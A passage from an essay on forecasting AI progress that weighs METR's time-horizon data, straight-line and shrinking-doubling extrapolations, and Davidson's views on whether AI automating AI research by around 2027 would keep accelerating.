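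The methods are also not independent, because most rely on what happened at one company over a few months. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. If much of the change was a single jump, as some readers of METR's chart suspect, the straight-line extrapolation would start from too high a rate.

None of the five simpler methods extends METR's time horizons, so Naam's comparison doesn't apply to them directly. Most of them also don't need shrinking doublings. The straight-line method, for example, assumes that research gets no faster than it is now and still predicts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Shrinking doublings matter much more for what happens after AI automates research. Davidson also separates these two questions, and the METR study changed his view of when AI will automate AI research much more than his view of whether progress would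 then keep accelerating. A company could replace all its researchers with AI in 2027, speed up greatly, and find that each doubling after that took longer than the last.
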